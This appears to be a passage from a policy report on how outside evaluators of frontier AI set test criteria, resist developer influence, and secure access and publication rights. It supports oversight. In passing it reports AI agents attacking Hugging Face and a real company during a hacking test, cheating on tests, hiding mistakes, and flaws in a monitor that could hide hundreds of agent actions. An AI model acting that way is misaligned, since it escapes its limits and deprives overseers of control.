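A log makes it harder to quietly remove an indicator or narrow a definition. NIST's public record of comments and OpenAI's list of recommendations from its gpt-oss reviewers are partial precedents.

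Answering comments takes time, and a company with a large policy team can send 200 of them to an evaluator with three staff. The evaluator could reasonably set a length limit and answer duplicates together. Engineers may write less candidly if they expect their comments to be published, and comments on dangerous capabilities will need redactions. The log's biggest weakness is that it can miss phone calls and meetings. An evaluator can write these up too, but one who wants to please the developer may not.

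People with a financial interest in the tested company shouldn't vote on the final evaluation criteria. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from AEF-1 that bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. Applying the same rule to votes on the criteria would be a small extension.

A mixed committee's voting rules can make a large difference to how much influence developers have. Suppose five of twelve members work for developers. If the committee needs consensus, any one of the five can block an indicator. If it needs a majority, which is seven votes, the five need only two allies to pass a decision. If the five may speak but not vote, any four of the other seven members can decide. A ban on voting should also cover employees of rival developers, who could gain from a test that their competitor fails.

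In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) come close to this design. They propose a group of experts to keep the EU's evaluation standards for general-purpose AI up to date, and consider placing it within either the AI Act's scientific panel or its advisory forum. Within the panel, the group's members would have to be independent of industry, and companies' experts would contribute from outside. Within the forum, those experts could be members.

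Paskov and colleagues also warn that conflict-of-interest rules can slow a group down and make it harder to get information from experts. Restrictions on hiring researchers with industry ties would make recruitment harder in a field already short of people. Recusal also does not address bias from friendship, shared beliefs or the hope of a job. An engineer who drafts a definition and then recuses themselves from the vote has already had most of the influence available.

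After the vote, the evaluator writes a dated plan that fixes the indicators, scoring and thresholds. Researchers in other fields call this preregistration, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for AI evaluations. In the network's version, evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. Kalkar and colleagues want the plan to specify the question, the exact version of the system, its intended use, the people it may affect, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion.

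A plan set before testing prevents anyone from choosing a scoring rule or moving a threshold after seeing the results. For example, before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, how to count cheating was a question about what to measure. After the test, everyone involved knew what result each counting rule gave.

Vague plans are the main problem, because a plan such as "We will assess hacking ability using appropriate methods" is compatible with any result. One test of a plan is whether two people who had never spoken to each other would reach the same verdict from the same raw data. The evaluator should also deposit the plan with a third party so that others can verify its date. One drawback of a precise plan is that a developer who reads all of it knows exactly what to train for.

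### During testing

An evaluation plan usually needs some changes when it is used on a new model. The automated judge may misread Kiswahili, for example, or the model may run out of tokens halfway through the tasks. The evaluator has to be free to make these changes, and the International Network's guidance on capability tests recommends recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review changes to the scope, budget or decision criteria.

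Readers most need to know how each change affected the results. If a larger token budget raises a model's success rate from 20% to 35%, the evaluator should publish both numbers so that readers can see the result without the change. This record also exposes a harness that somebody picked for its score. But an evaluator can justify almost any change, and few people will read a log with sixty entries. The report should therefore list separately any change that moved an indicator across a threshold.

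Developers have useful advice about settings, and evaluators can test it before adopting it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests dividing a test's items into three groups that don't overlap. Evaluators examine two to five items to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and save the remaining 20–30% for the final result. The Network describes tuning on the final items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. A developer could suggest a setting, and the evaluator could try it on the tuning items and keep it if it helps. The final score would then come from items that neither of them had used to choose the setting.

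A developer can advise on evaluation criteria without deciding them only if it does not see the final items. Hiding the items also stops the developer from training its model on them or objecting individually to those the model fails.

However, hidden sets need to be large. Suppose a test has 300 items and the evaluator saves 75 for the final result. If the model fails 10% of those, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, too wide to show whether the true failure rate is above or below a 9% pass mark. A margin of one point would take about 3,500 items. According to the guidance, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of items in each group usually matters more.

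Prompts also have to pass through the developer's servers. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on how developers handle them. Google DeepMind and xAI reported that they neither logged nor kept outside evaluators' prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI offered not to keep them on request, where technically feasible. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit not to store or analyse such material without the evaluator's permission. Outside evaluators can't easily check whether companies do what they say.

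Keeping test items secret also makes faulty ones harder to find. OpenAI found the faulty test cases in SWE-bench Verified because it could examine them. An evaluator that keeps all its items secret should have a third party inspect a sample, and should publish old items when it replaces them.

Evaluators will notice things they didn't plan to look for. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to keep these exploratory findings separate from the planned tests. If an evaluator runs 40 extra checks on a sound model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the evaluator should expect about two false alarms. The separation also means a developer can't ask the evaluator to put a flattering extra result into the main score.

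The most important finding may be one that nobody planned to look for, such as that an agent left a hacking test and attacked a real company. A developer could dismiss such a finding as "only exploratory", so the plan should specify what happens after a serious surprise. A sensible rule would be to test for that behaviour again, with fresh items, before anyone reaches a verdict.

### After testing

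The developer should be able to correct facts in the evaluator's report but not its conclusions. For example, the developer can point out that the evaluator tested the March version of the model instead of the April one, and both sides can check this against the logs. If the developer argues that the evaluator did not get the best out of the model, the evaluator can test that claim or print it beside the finding, but doesn't have to accept it. A short deadline for corrections limits how long they can delay the report.

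Some current arrangements come close to the reverse, with outside evaluators advising and developers deciding. OpenAI let outside evaluators of GPT-5 check its summaries of their work for accuracy but kept the final say over what went into its own report on the model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind let outside evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro choose their methods, but its own staff then rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports, which left the evaluators very little say in how their results were interpreted.

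Kalkar and colleagues would let a company respond to the final findings by fixing the problem or disputing it with reasons. After a fix, the evaluator tests again and checks that the repair hasn't broken something else. The retest should use new hidden items, because a company can correct the particular answers it got wrong without fixing the underlying fault.

One proposal would create separate bodies for two kinds of dispute. An arbitration authority would make binding decisions about access. A company that objected to an access request would have to suggest an alternative, much as online platforms can under the EU's Digital Services Act when researchers ask for data. Disputes about the findings would go to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. The panel is modeled on the power of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to require an independent expert review of a firm.

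A neutral panel spares the evaluator from negotiating its conclusions with the company that controls its access, but it costs money and takes weeks. A finding should stand until the panel reports, because otherwise a company gains by disputing everything. The panel also may not be very neutral, since most people qualified to sit on it come from the same small profession as the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would keep unresolved disagreements in the record, so readers can at least see where the experts disagree.

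Withholding access needs a different remedy. Suppose the plan lists ten indicators and the model passes if their average failure rate is below 9%. The developer hands over documents slowly, and the evaluator has time for only seven, which average 8%. If the report ignores the missing three, the model passes. But to pass on all ten, the missing three would have to average less than:

(10 × 9 − 7 × 8) ÷ 3 = 34 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.3%

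Nobody knows whether they do. If they average 15%, the model fails with 10.1%. The correct verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the evaluator can publish the 11.3% figure to show what result the missing tests would have needed.

An evaluator should also explain why evidence is missing. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish information that doesn't exist from information that a company can't or won't release. In one of their examples, Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software firm, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithm, and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely records. An agency in that position may be harmed by the missing information more than it is responsible for it. Evidence may also be missing because the evaluator was slow or lacked a valid method, and the developer shouldn't be blamed for that.

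Even with this rule, a company that withholds access may do better than one that fails the evaluation, because "insufficient evidence" sounds much milder than "dangerous" in a headline. If a company can release its model after either finding, it has an incentive to withhold access when it expects to fail. For the most serious harms, both findings would need to have the same consequence until the missing evidence is available.

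### Adding indicators without striking any

A simple compromise would let developers add indicators but never remove them. This seems safe because everything the evaluator wanted to measure stays in the test. It also lets the evaluator use what an honest developer knows.

The rule fails if the verdict depends on an average. Suppose the evaluator's ten indicators have an average failure rate of 10%, and the model needs less than 9% to pass. The developer adds three reasonable indicators on which the model does well, with an average failure rate of 4%. The new average is:

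(10 × 10 + 3 × 4) ÷ 13 = 112 ÷ 13 ≈ 8.6%

The model passes, although it gives the same answers as before. The ten original indicators now make up only 77% of the score. Two additions at 4% would have brought the average to exactly 9%, just short of a pass. Two would have been enough if the model had a perfect score on them, because the average would have been 8.3%. The developer can do this without seeing any official results. It only has to suggest indicators that its model does well on, such as refusing to write racial slurs.

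The evaluator can prevent this by keeping its original ten indicators as a core set, reporting their average separately and basing the verdict on that average alone. Alternatively, it can set a threshold for each indicator. In the table, the worst of the original ten has a failure rate of 16%.

| Rule for passing | Original ten | After the developer adds three |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all indicators below 9% | 10%, fail | 8.6%, pass |
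| Average of the core ten below 9% | 10%, fail | 10%, fail |
| Every indicator below 12% | Worst is 16%, fail | Worst is 16%, fail |

If a model must meet a threshold on every indicator, adding an indicator can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. The drawback is that a sound model can fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each indicator, and failures are independent, it will fail at least one of ten about 40% of the time. Requiring a second failure on the same indicator, using fresh items, reduces that to about 2.5%, but also gives a dangerous model a second chance to pass.

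A core set is less sensitive to luck, but its average can hide a very bad result. It is probably best to use a core average for most harms and set separate limits for the few that good behaviour elsewhere should not offset, such as helping people build biological weapons. The International Network's guidance supports this in general terms, since it advises evaluators to measure the parts of a concept separately and mentions worst-case statistics as suitable for assessing risk.

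Neither arrangement protects the evaluator's time. If three additions take two of the evaluator's four days, the evaluator may not have time to run some of the core tests. The evaluator should therefore run developers' additions last, and at the developer's expense.

### How two indices take evidence from companies

Two public indices already use evidence from companies but give them no role in setting the indicators. Both grade companies rather than individual models, and each uses only some of the procedures above.

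The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The Institute selects the indicators itself. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military use of their AI. The companies probably would not have proposed the indicator on military use themselves.

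Companies contribute through a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine companies answered. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond can get a lower score. This is similar to the insufficient-evidence rule, but milder. The Institute says it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Seven outside experts then grade the companies, mostly in the areas they know best, and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. This makes the index hard to game by adding easy indicators, because the experts can ignore trivial ones. Extra indicators also can't increase an area's share of the overall grade, which is an average of the six area grades. But without fixed weights, two experts can give different grades on the same evidence, and readers can't recalculate the result.

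The methodology has four steps, from choosing indicators to grading, and none of them lets a company respond to a draft grade. Keeping developers out of the choice of indicators protects the index from their interests, but the indicators still reflect the Institute's own views. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reject that policy and still test its models carefully.

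Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies more chances to reply. It measures how much they disclose about their models, not how safe the models are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes three editions, each with 100 indicators. The index team writes the indicators, and an advisory board and other AI researchers reviewed them for the latest edition. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure, so a company can work out what it has to publish.

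In 2023 the team scored ten companies on public information and sent them the scores to rebut. In 2024 it kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports, and 14 did. They published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because of these disclosures, which the index was meant to encourage. Part of the rise came from the new method, because the 2023 scores covered only what was already public.

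For the 2025 edition, the team rewrote many of the indicators and scored 13 companies. It had to gather the information itself for six of them. The average score was about 41, down from 58. Some companies had stopped disclosing certain information, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop this explains because the indicators and the group of companies also changed.

Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. They attribute this to effort. Open companies may also be more willing to engage, or a company with an employee free to argue its case may pick up points that another misses. A safety evaluator that invites replies will face the same problem, and could partly address it by looking for the same kinds of missing evidence on behalf of companies that don't reply.

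The index's team also disclosed a conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, started a job in October 2025 at Google, which the index scores. According to the paper, the team had finalised the scores by then, he took no further part, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Google's score fell by six points in that edition. Basing recusal on the start date is convenient, but job talks begin earlier, so a stricter rule would apply from the first serious conversation.

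### Audit cards

Readers can't judge any of these procedures unless evaluators report them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format for this, either as a separate document or as part of an existing report. It has six headings:

- *Who* the auditors are, including their expertise and background.
- *What* they evaluated and for what purpose, and when the result will go out of date.
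- *How* they tested it and interpreted the scores.
- *Access and resources*, such as time, money, computing power and the version of the model.
- *Integrity*, which covers how someone chose the auditors and who paid them.
- *Review*, which covers independent checks and how readers can request corrections.

The auditors should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

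The researchers used this template to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, with 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on access (0.35) and worst of all on integrity (0.15). None explained when its findings would become obsolete. Evaluators mostly left out the information readers would need to look for a developer's influence.

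Rules for evaluators had similar gaps. Only eight of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for disclosures about integrity, and only two called for disclosures about access and resources.

The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how well the evaluators did their work. An evaluator who admits that nobody reviewed the report, and explains why, can get full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that cards take time to fill in and that outsiders may struggle to verify them. None of the six headings specifically covers who proposed or opposed each indicator, so a card would need to link to the comment log.

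### A model protocol

The protocol below assigns each choice to somebody. An evaluator with four days can't do all of it. The arbitrator and the dispute panel need an institution to support them, but the first draft, the dated plan, the record of changes and the insufficient-evidence finding need little more than a document and some discipline.

In the last column, "tested" means that people have used the step and reported a result that outsiders can check. "In use" means only that somebody does it, and "proposed" means that it is still an idea, at least for AI safety tests. Nobody appears to have tried the whole protocol.

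| Choice | Who decides | Who advises, and how | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms the rules should cover | Public authority | Affected groups in hearings; developer and evaluator in public comments | Enacted in Connecticut's pilot |
| Definition of each harm | Affected groups and evaluator together | Developer, through the comment log | Tested in arthritis trials; proposed for AI |
| Core indicators and tasks | Evaluator, without anyone who has a financial interest | Affected groups before the first draft; developer after it, through the log | Evaluators' choice in use; log and vote proposed |
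| Extra indicators outside the core | Developer, at its own expense | Evaluator, on whether they measure anything useful | Proposed |
| Harness and settings | Evaluator | Developer, with evidence that a setting helps | Tested on a capability benchmark, ARC-AGI-3 |
| Scoring rule | Evaluator, in a dated plan | Native speakers, by checking automated judges; developer, by reporting faulty items | Dated plans in use; checks by affected groups proposed |
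| Thresholds and their consequences | Public authority; without a law, developer and evaluator agree before testing | Affected groups, on how much harm is tolerable | Proposed; developers often set their own |
| Final test items | Evaluator, who keeps them hidden | A third party, by inspecting a sample | Hidden items in use at AILuminate; inspection proposed |
| Changes during testing | Evaluator, with outside review of any that could alter the verdict | Developer, through the log | Logging recommended in official guidance; review proposed |
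| Access to models and documents | Arbitrator appointed by a public authority, if the two sides disagree | Developer, by offering alternatives | Proposed |
| Evidence about the company | Developer supplies it; evaluator judges it | – | Tested in the Transparency Index, for disclosure only |
| Verdict, including "insufficient evidence" | Evaluator; a neutral panel hears disputes | Developer, by correcting facts and publishing a reply | Factual corrections in use; panel and insufficient-evidence rule proposed |
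| How to repair a fault | Developer | Evaluator, by testing again with new items | Proposed as a formal step |

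## Contracts, funding and law that protect the evaluator's choice of criteria

A developer that loses an argument about criteria can still end the evaluator's access, choose a milder evaluator next time, or block the report. A comment log and a dated plan don't prevent this. Suppose an evaluator insists on measuring how often a company's agents hide their mistakes. The company objects in writing, the evaluator replies in the log and keeps the indicator, and the company lets the contract expire. The next evaluator can see from the log which indicator was disputed before the contract ended, and may leave it out.

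Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. An evaluator can refuse such terms, but then the test may go to someone else or not happen at all.

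### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control by the company. OpenAI agreed within days. In October Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, the companies still wanted strict editorial control. One person said Anthropic seemed to have shifted its position in talks with some evaluators by 8 October.

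The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These precautions are reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, the way a company rewards its model during training may be commercially valuable and also explain why the model cheats.

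Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators control their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish if they have worked with it before. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models operate and the two sides build a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

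Anthropic's reply is unusual because it mentions criteria, while most of the argument has been about findings. But the exception for new firms weakens the reply considerably, because an evaluator that needs approval to publish has a reason to avoid awkward indicators.

There is now some direct evidence of self-restraint by evaluators, which normally leaves no trace. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. After OpenAI commented on their report, they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but they stood by their findings and said the report had lost nothing else important to its conclusions. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. This admission covers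 only the writing of the report, but the same worry could also affect what evaluators choose to investigate.

### Anthropic's tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

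Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. According to Clubic, it can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the hidden information. METR's embedded team doesn't share its work with other METR researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects.

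METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- *Tier 1.* The evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- *Tier 2.* The evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge in public.
- *Tier 3.* The evaluator has similar publication rights, plus access close to an employee's.

Starting new evaluators on less sensitive work is sensible, because Anthropic needs to know whether they can keep information confidential. The drawback is that Anthropic also decides who moves up. SecureBio, for instance, is in tier 1 and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio may well write a harsh review anyway, but it would be criticising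 the company that decides whether it gets those rights and access.

A review of a company's report also starts from the company's own account of the risks. METR has published reviews of two sections of the same August report, one on misalignment and one on automated research, according to its list of posts. A reviewer can say that a section measures the wrong thing, but is less likely to notice a danger that has no section. METR's embedded team can look for such dangers itself, which is the main advantage of tier 3 for choosing criteria.

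Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture raises more doubts. Anthropic directly pays Accenture's AI business, Faculty, which will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

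Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large firms adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture therefore earns money when its clients trust Claude, and a finding that Claude is unsafe could hurt its sales. The arrangement seems to break the condition in the evaluators' open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requirement, reported by Clubic, that evaluators should not depend on it financially.

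None of this shows that Faculty will choose lenient indicators. Anthropic and Accenture could make the arrangement easier to trust by publishing Faculty's criteria before testing, so others could look for gaps. In September the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

### OpenAI's pilots

In OpenAI's first arrangement of this kind, a trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

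OpenAI gave evaluators somewhat better terms in the four agreements it announced on 16 November. It wants Apollo Research to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not behaved this way during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

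*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists most of Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and certain periods.

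OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee contacts the assessors, the company must be involved before they talk substantively, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet.

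These limits affect the criteria as well as the evidence. An engineer who knows that a monitor ignores a certain kind of file can give an evaluator an idea for an indicator that the evaluator wouldn't get from documents. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo could still use the tip to design a test, if the test fits one of the four claims, but engineers whom OpenAI hasn't approved are much less likely to share it.

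Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety employees in October, and two of them believe it was for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC (2026). OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and disputes that staff have reason to fear speaking to evaluators. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, other employees may decide that talking to an evaluator isn't worth the risk.

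METR's agreement with OpenAI lets METR choose its criteria but limits the scope of its evaluation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities and decides what to search for within that run, but it can't investigate another run if it suspects a problem there. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but the test will miss any problem that appears only in a smaller run, however good METR's indicators are.

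Transluce's task is the most relevant to indicator choice because Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and could find things that OpenAI forgot to measure. However, it has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access, and Transluce could lose that opportunity if it displeases OpenAI.

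The fourth firm, Goodfire, studies what happens inside a model as it works. It will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work is closer to technical help than to an independent check, which is fine unless someone presents it to the public as an audit.

| Arrangement | Scope and control of criteria | Access | Publication | Pay from developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
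| METR at Anthropic | METR controls its criteria | Close to an employee's, with fixed exclusions | No veto; METR can challenge redactions publicly | None |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews one chapter of a risk report | Limited | Anthropic must approve | – |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Attacks, safeguards and alignment; details unsettled in September | Unsettled in September | Unsettled in September | Yes |
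| METR at OpenAI | METR sets priorities within one training run | Model versions and records from that run | After redaction of confidential information | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims | Selected models, periods and staff | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and staff | No results on internal-only models | – |
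| Goodfire at OpenAI | Debugging and monitoring of training | Internal models and systems | Publishes some findings | – |

The table's entry of "None" for METR does not count its free use of AI companies' models. METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly the strongest in the table. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for offering each assessor different terms, with very different amounts of time and access. Different tasks need different access, but negotiating separately leaves each small organisation to bargain alone with a very large company. A common contract would let evaluators refuse weak terms together.

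### What a contract would need

Most of these terms protect an evaluator's conclusions but leave the company a large say in what the evaluator examines. So an evaluator with full editorial control can still publish an honest report that covers only a narrow question.

To protect the criteria more directly, the contract could let the evaluator widen the scope when it finds something unexpected, unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* contains a similar rule for access, under which a developer that turns down an evaluator's request for more information must have a specific reason and explain it. The contract could also exempt the list of indicators from redaction, except for details that would help an attacker, because readers may otherwise learn that a model passed without knowing what it was tested for.

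Ending the contract is harder to regulate. The parties could agree on a minimum term and require the company to publish its reason for ending the work early. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An evaluator with two years of guaranteed access is freer to choose an unpopular indicator in the first month than one on a six-week pilot, which may be thinking about the next pilot from the start.

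Legal trouble may make companies more cautious about such promises. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has reason to fear that an evaluator's notes will be used in court. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle disclosures that a court or authority compels, so that this fear doesn't determine what evaluators may look at.

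A contract also can't stop a company from choosing a different evaluator next time, or from not having one at all.

### Credit ratings and the choice of a milder judge

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the main agencies have mostly charged the companies and banks that issue the debt, a model called issuer-pays. An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the one whose view is most favourable.

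Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A, the top grade, in 2006. The banks' payments were not the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. An agency paid by somebody else could have made the same mistake.

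Credit ratings are a close parallel to AI evaluation because each agency writes its own criteria. An agency can attract customers without falsifying a rating by adopting a method that gives more securities a high grade and applying it honestly, and agencies with stricter methods lose business.

Choosing among evaluators can raise the pass rate even if none of them softens anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three evaluators uses different but reasonable criteria, and a borderline model has a 30% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one evaluator passes the model is:

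1 − 0.7³ = 1 − 0.343 ≈ 66%

Consider a developer whose system has a 30% chance of passing with each of three independent evaluators. If the developer can try all three in private and publish one result, its chance of a pass more than doubles. If somebody else assigns the evaluator, the chance stays at 30%. The gain would be smaller if the evaluators shared most of their criteria, because their results would tend to agree.

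In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, so that issuers could no longer choose who rated them. The final law instead required the financial regulator to study the idea, and issuers still choose. One objection to assignment is that an agency guaranteed work has less reason to do it well, so whoever assigns evaluators also has to check their quality.

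### A common fund

In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

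METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, according to CNBC, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. A few large companies could therefore support several organisations of METR's size. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, although for now it pays Accenture itself.

The fund would give evaluators less reason to please a particular customer, but it wouldn't determine who writes the criteria. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to keep a list of approved evaluation methods, drawn up with input from industry, academia and non-profits. Developers who lost influence over individual evaluators could then regain it through the committee that approves the methods. An assessor with a new indicator that developers dislike might even be worse off than now, because it would need the committee's permission to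 use the indicator. The committee would therefore need to bar people with a financial interest from voting.

Random assignment also requires several competent evaluators to choose from. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many of them specialise. If only three can test models on dangerous biology, each will evaluate the same companies again every few years.

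The fund can't give an evaluator access to a model either, so companies that join would have to promise to give access to whichever evaluator the fund sends.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on assigned evaluators comes from pollution audits in India. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat.

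The researchers left about half the plants under the old system and randomly chose the rest for a new one, which changed several things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

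Under the old system, auditors' readings tended to cluster just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but about 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Many of the auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, where the plants they audited had not hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

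The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with those of the other plants, mainly because the worst polluters cut theirs. Accurate audits probably had this effect because the state regulator could punish serious violations. No regulator has comparable power over most of what AI evaluators measure.

The experiment combined random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, so it can't show how much each contributed. A fund that assigns AI evaluators but never checks their work shouldn't expect the same result.

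A more important limitation is that the Gujarat auditors did not choose the criteria. The state had already decided which pollutants to measure and the maximum level allowed for each, so the experiment tested whether auditors would report honestly under fixed criteria, not whether independent auditors choose better ones. If auditors had been free to choose the pollutants, an auditor hired by the plant could have left out the worst pollutant and reported the others accurately, and a technician who repeated the readings would have found nothing wrong.

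Auditors who no longer depend on a plant would probably also choose tougher indicators, because the motive to please is the same in both cases, but nobody has tested this. Researchers could test it by adapting the proposed experiment with panels of evaluators so that the developer selects and pays some panels and a central fund assigns and pays the others.

### Laws and bills

Legislators can bar developers from refusing an evaluation, but they must also decide who writes the test. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) treats developing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it as separate steps. It examines nine auditing regimes, mostly American. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while public bodies oversee the auditors.

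Public bodies tend to do more of the checking when the potential harm to outsiders is severe, the risk is uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking is expensive. Advanced AI meets all four conditions, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical model tests. Their study describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure which division catches the most problems.

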